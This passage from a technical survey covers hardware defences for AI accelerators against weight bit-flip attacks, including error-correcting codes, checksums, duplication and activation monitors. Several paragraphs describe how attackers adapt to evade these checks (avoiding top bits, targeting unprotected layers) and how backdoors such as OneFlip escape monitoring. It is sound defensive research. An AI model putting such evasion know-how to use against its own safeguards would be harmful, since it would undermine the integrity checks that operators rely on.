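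The checker Rahaman and colleagues chose raises an alarm when it detects an error and leaves the repair to software. The array keeps running in the meantime, so the system has to discard any answer computed with the bad weights. They also tried a version that could correct two flips per block, but it silently changed about 47% of blocks with three flips into other wrong values and would have needed a buffer as large as the whole weight file.

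The hardware test used a small network of 140,384 weights, and the checker handled one weight per clock cycle. To keep up with the first TPU's Weight Memory, which delivers about 49 bytes per cycle, the checker would need many more circuits. The secret sequence comes from a simple generator, and anyone who observes about 40 bits of its output can predict the bits that follow. The researchers suggest a stronger cipher, which would take up more chip area.

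SANAI can repair weights in software with an error-correcting code. It protects the top few bits in the most sensitive layers and stores the check bits in the low bits of other layers. A secret shuffle spreads neighbouring weights across different code words, so an attacker cannot easily put more errors in one code word than the code can correct. After 500 chosen bit flips, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10.1% without protection and 94.9% with it. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 160 flips lowered the MMLU score from 70% to 37%, and the code restored it to 70%.

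RADAR and SANAI check only weights, so they miss biases and scale factors that take other paths. Unlike a check in DRAM, a check just before the array could catch the parameter-swapping Trojan, unless whoever inserted the Trojan also knew the secret or had disabled the checker.

### Checking the arithmetic

Once the weights are in the array, hardware can check the matrix product itself with a method called algorithm-based fault tolerance. For example:

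```
activations      weights       product
 [ 1  2 ]        [ 5  6 ]      [ 19  22 ]
 [ 3  4 ]   ×    [ 7  8 ]  =   [ 43  50 ]
```

The rows of the weight matrix add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying the activations by these sums gives 1×11 + 2×15 = 41 and 3×11 + 4×15 = 93, which are also the row sums of the product. Similarly, the activation columns add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying these sums by the weights gives 62 and 72, the column sums of the product.

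If a glitch turns the 50 into 58, the sums of the product's second row and second column are both 8 too high. The error must be where they cross, so the hardware can correct it by subtracting 8 from that entry.

The check detects a wrong weight only if the system computed the weight sums before the weight changed. Suppose a flip in DRAM changes the 8 to a 9, so the product's rows add up to 43 and 97. If the chip computes the weight sums after loading the weights, it gets 11 and 16. The expected totals are then also 43 and 97, and the check misses the error. If software computed the original sums, 11 and 15, before deployment and kept them somewhere safe, the expected totals are 41 and 93, and the check detects the error.

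A weight-stationary array can do the row check by holding the weight sums in extra columns. In the worked layer, a sum of 128 weights needs up to 15 bits, so it would take two 8-bit columns. These would fit because half of the array's 256 columns are idle. Engineers have built such checks into tiled matrix units, increasing area by less than 2% and latency by less than 8%.

The comparison must come before the chip rescales the sums, rounds them and applies ReLU, because the totals no longer match afterwards. It therefore misses wrong scale factors and, on a design like NVDLA, wrong biases. A wrong activation passes the row check because the chip uses it for both the product and the prediction. In floating point, rounding makes the two totals differ slightly even without an error, so the check needs a tolerance and can miss small errors.

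Duplication, in which the chip computes something twice and compares the results, covers operations that do not fit this pattern. Duplicating a whole network would double the arithmetic, but designers can duplicate only the parts where errors do the most harm. Running AlexNet's last layer twice would add only 0.6% to the network's multiplications. Biases, scale factors and the circuits that generate addresses are also good candidates, because they are small and affect many outputs.

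When a calculation is run twice to detect errors, each run needs its own copy of the weights. If both runs read the same wrong weight from DRAM, they will produce the same wrong answer, and comparing them won't reveal the error. A permanently faulty processing element (PE) will also cause matching errors unless the second run uses a different PE. Running the two calculations at different times makes it harder for a single glitch to corrupt both.

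### Monitoring activations

Hardware can also look for the effects of an attack instead of checking particular values. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, October 2026) proposed counters that summarise each layer's activations, for example by their average, spread and share of zeros. A small neural network on the chip compares these figures with a stored profile of normal behaviour to detect tampering with the model.

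How well this works depends on how much the flip changes the weight. These results are for 32-bit floating-point weights:

| Bits flipped | Detection accuracy | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 1–2% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5–7% |
| Significand | 70–75% | 15–20% |

Detection accuracy was at least 93.8% against attackers who knew about the counters and chose flips to avoid disturbing them. After detecting an attack, BARE-AI finds the layers that behave most unusually and resets the extreme weights in each to that layer's average. This raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.1% to 67.4%, close to its original 69.8%. It helped language models much less. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy rose from 22% to 27%, compared with 67.3% before the attack.

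The counters and detector add less than 4% to the area of an Eyeriss-style chip, less than 3% to its energy use and about 10% to its running time. This overhead stays the same however many bits an attacker flips, whereas an error-correcting code (ECC) needs more check bits to handle more flips. The monitor's data takes a few kilobytes of on-chip memory, which Rowhammer cannot reach and ECC can protect with little overhead.

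The detection figures are probably optimistic for a real chip. Rahaman and colleagues measured them with a larger set of detectors running as software on a GPU, not with the small network in the hardware design. One of the most useful signals in their analysis was the loss, which a chip in use cannot calculate because it does not have the correct answers. The detectors also raised false alarms, at a rate of 4.2% for single random flips. If that rate applied to every image, a camera processing 30 images a second would raise more than one false alarm per second.

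In principle, monitoring could catch damage that weight checks miss, such as a wrong bias or scale factor, because these also change the activations. A backdoor like OneFlip would be much harder to catch because it hardly changes the activations until an image contains the trigger, and by then the network is already giving the attacker's answer.

### Stronger protection for the most sensitive bits

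Since high bits matter most, a designer could save area and energy by protecting only those. Mubarik and colleagues at AMD tested this in July 2026 on 16 models, including language models, image classifiers and image generators. They flipped the same bit position in every value of a tensor and counted how many low bits could go unprotected before quality fell noticeably.

| Format | Low bits that can go unprotected | Largest change if all of them flip |
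|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 6 | 6% |
| bfloat16 | 4 | 12% |
| 32-bit floating point (FP32) | 15 | 0.4% |

The last column follows from the formats. The limits come from the most sensitive models, which generate images from text. Most of the others tolerated several more unprotected bits. The transition from tolerable to damaging bits was sharp. When the researchers flipped bit 11 in 1% of the values in Llama-3 8B's FP16 calculations, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 7.0, close to the normal 6.6. When they flipped bit 12 instead, it was 98.6.

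One design gives the sign and exponent the strongest error-correcting code, the upper significand bits a weaker one, and the low bits none. This made the error-correction circuits 27.8% smaller. Running the less important part of the memory at a lower voltage also cut the energy of bfloat16 reads by about 17%, not counting the circuits that connect the two voltages.

The main objection is that these experiments tested faults, whereas an attacker will adapt to whatever is left unprotected. Flipping the same bit position in every value raises some values and lowers others, but an attacker could choose several low bits to flip in each value so that all the changes push towards the same wrong answer. In bfloat16 this could move a value by as much as 12%, and the tests do not show that such a change is harmless. The AMD design limits this risk by using the scheme only for values that the chip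 computes during inference. Weights, inputs and control data keep full ECC, so an attacker would have to repeat the flips for each new input.

There is direct evidence of how attackers can adapt to defenses that protect weights. Li and colleagues found that an attacker who avoided the top bits to evade RADAR needed about 30 flips instead of 10 to do similar damage to ResNet-20. A third signature bit lets RADAR catch these flips too, but the attacker could then target lower bits. When SANAI's software code protected a small language model, an attacker who knew the layout needed about 600 carefully placed errors to match the damage of 26 flips on the unprotected model. With the secret shuffle, the same kind of attack failed even with 1,300 errors.

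Leaving whole layers unprotected is riskier. When SANAI covered 10% of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, it corrected every error in that part after a 500-flip attack, but accuracy was only 1.5% because of damage to the other 90%. CoarseHammer exploits the same problem in tensors by attacking the small high-precision values that many weight defences leave out. Partial protection is therefore most useful when it covers the high bits of every layer and includes the biases and scale factors.

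### Defences by location

| Location | Attack | Defence | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-chip memory | Rowhammer | SECDED | 12.5% more storage | three or more flips in a word; normal writes by an attacker |
| Off-chip memory and bus | copying, tampering, replay | encryption with tags and on-chip counters | under 1% to about 5% slower | visible addresses; forced shutdowns |
| Page tables | redirected addresses | table of permitted translations; IOMMU | depends on the system | corrupted data that the driver trusts |
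| Instructions and the scale factors in them | altered program or wrong addresses | signed hash of executed instructions | 4.8 ms per signature on GuardNN's prototype | users must know the correct program |
| Weights entering the array | bit flips; swapped parameters | SANAI's hardware checker | 0.41% more area | biases and scale factors; answers computed before the repair |
| Biases and separately stored scale factors | bit flips | three copies and a majority vote | 1.4% of the worked layer's storage for biases | changes made before copying |
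| On-chip buffers | glitches and electromagnetic pulses | SECDED | 12.5% more storage | many flips at once; wrong values stored with valid check bits |
| Array and accumulators | glitches; faulty PEs | checksums on matrix products | under 2% more area | wrong activations; errors after the sums |
| Control circuits | glitches | duplication | doubles the protected circuits | a disturbance that affects both copies |
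| Chip as a whole | tampering that changes activations | BARE-AI's monitors | under 4% more area, about 10% slower | small changes; backdoors; false alarms |
| Weights in use | power and electromagnetic analysis | none of the above | – | needs separate countermeasures |
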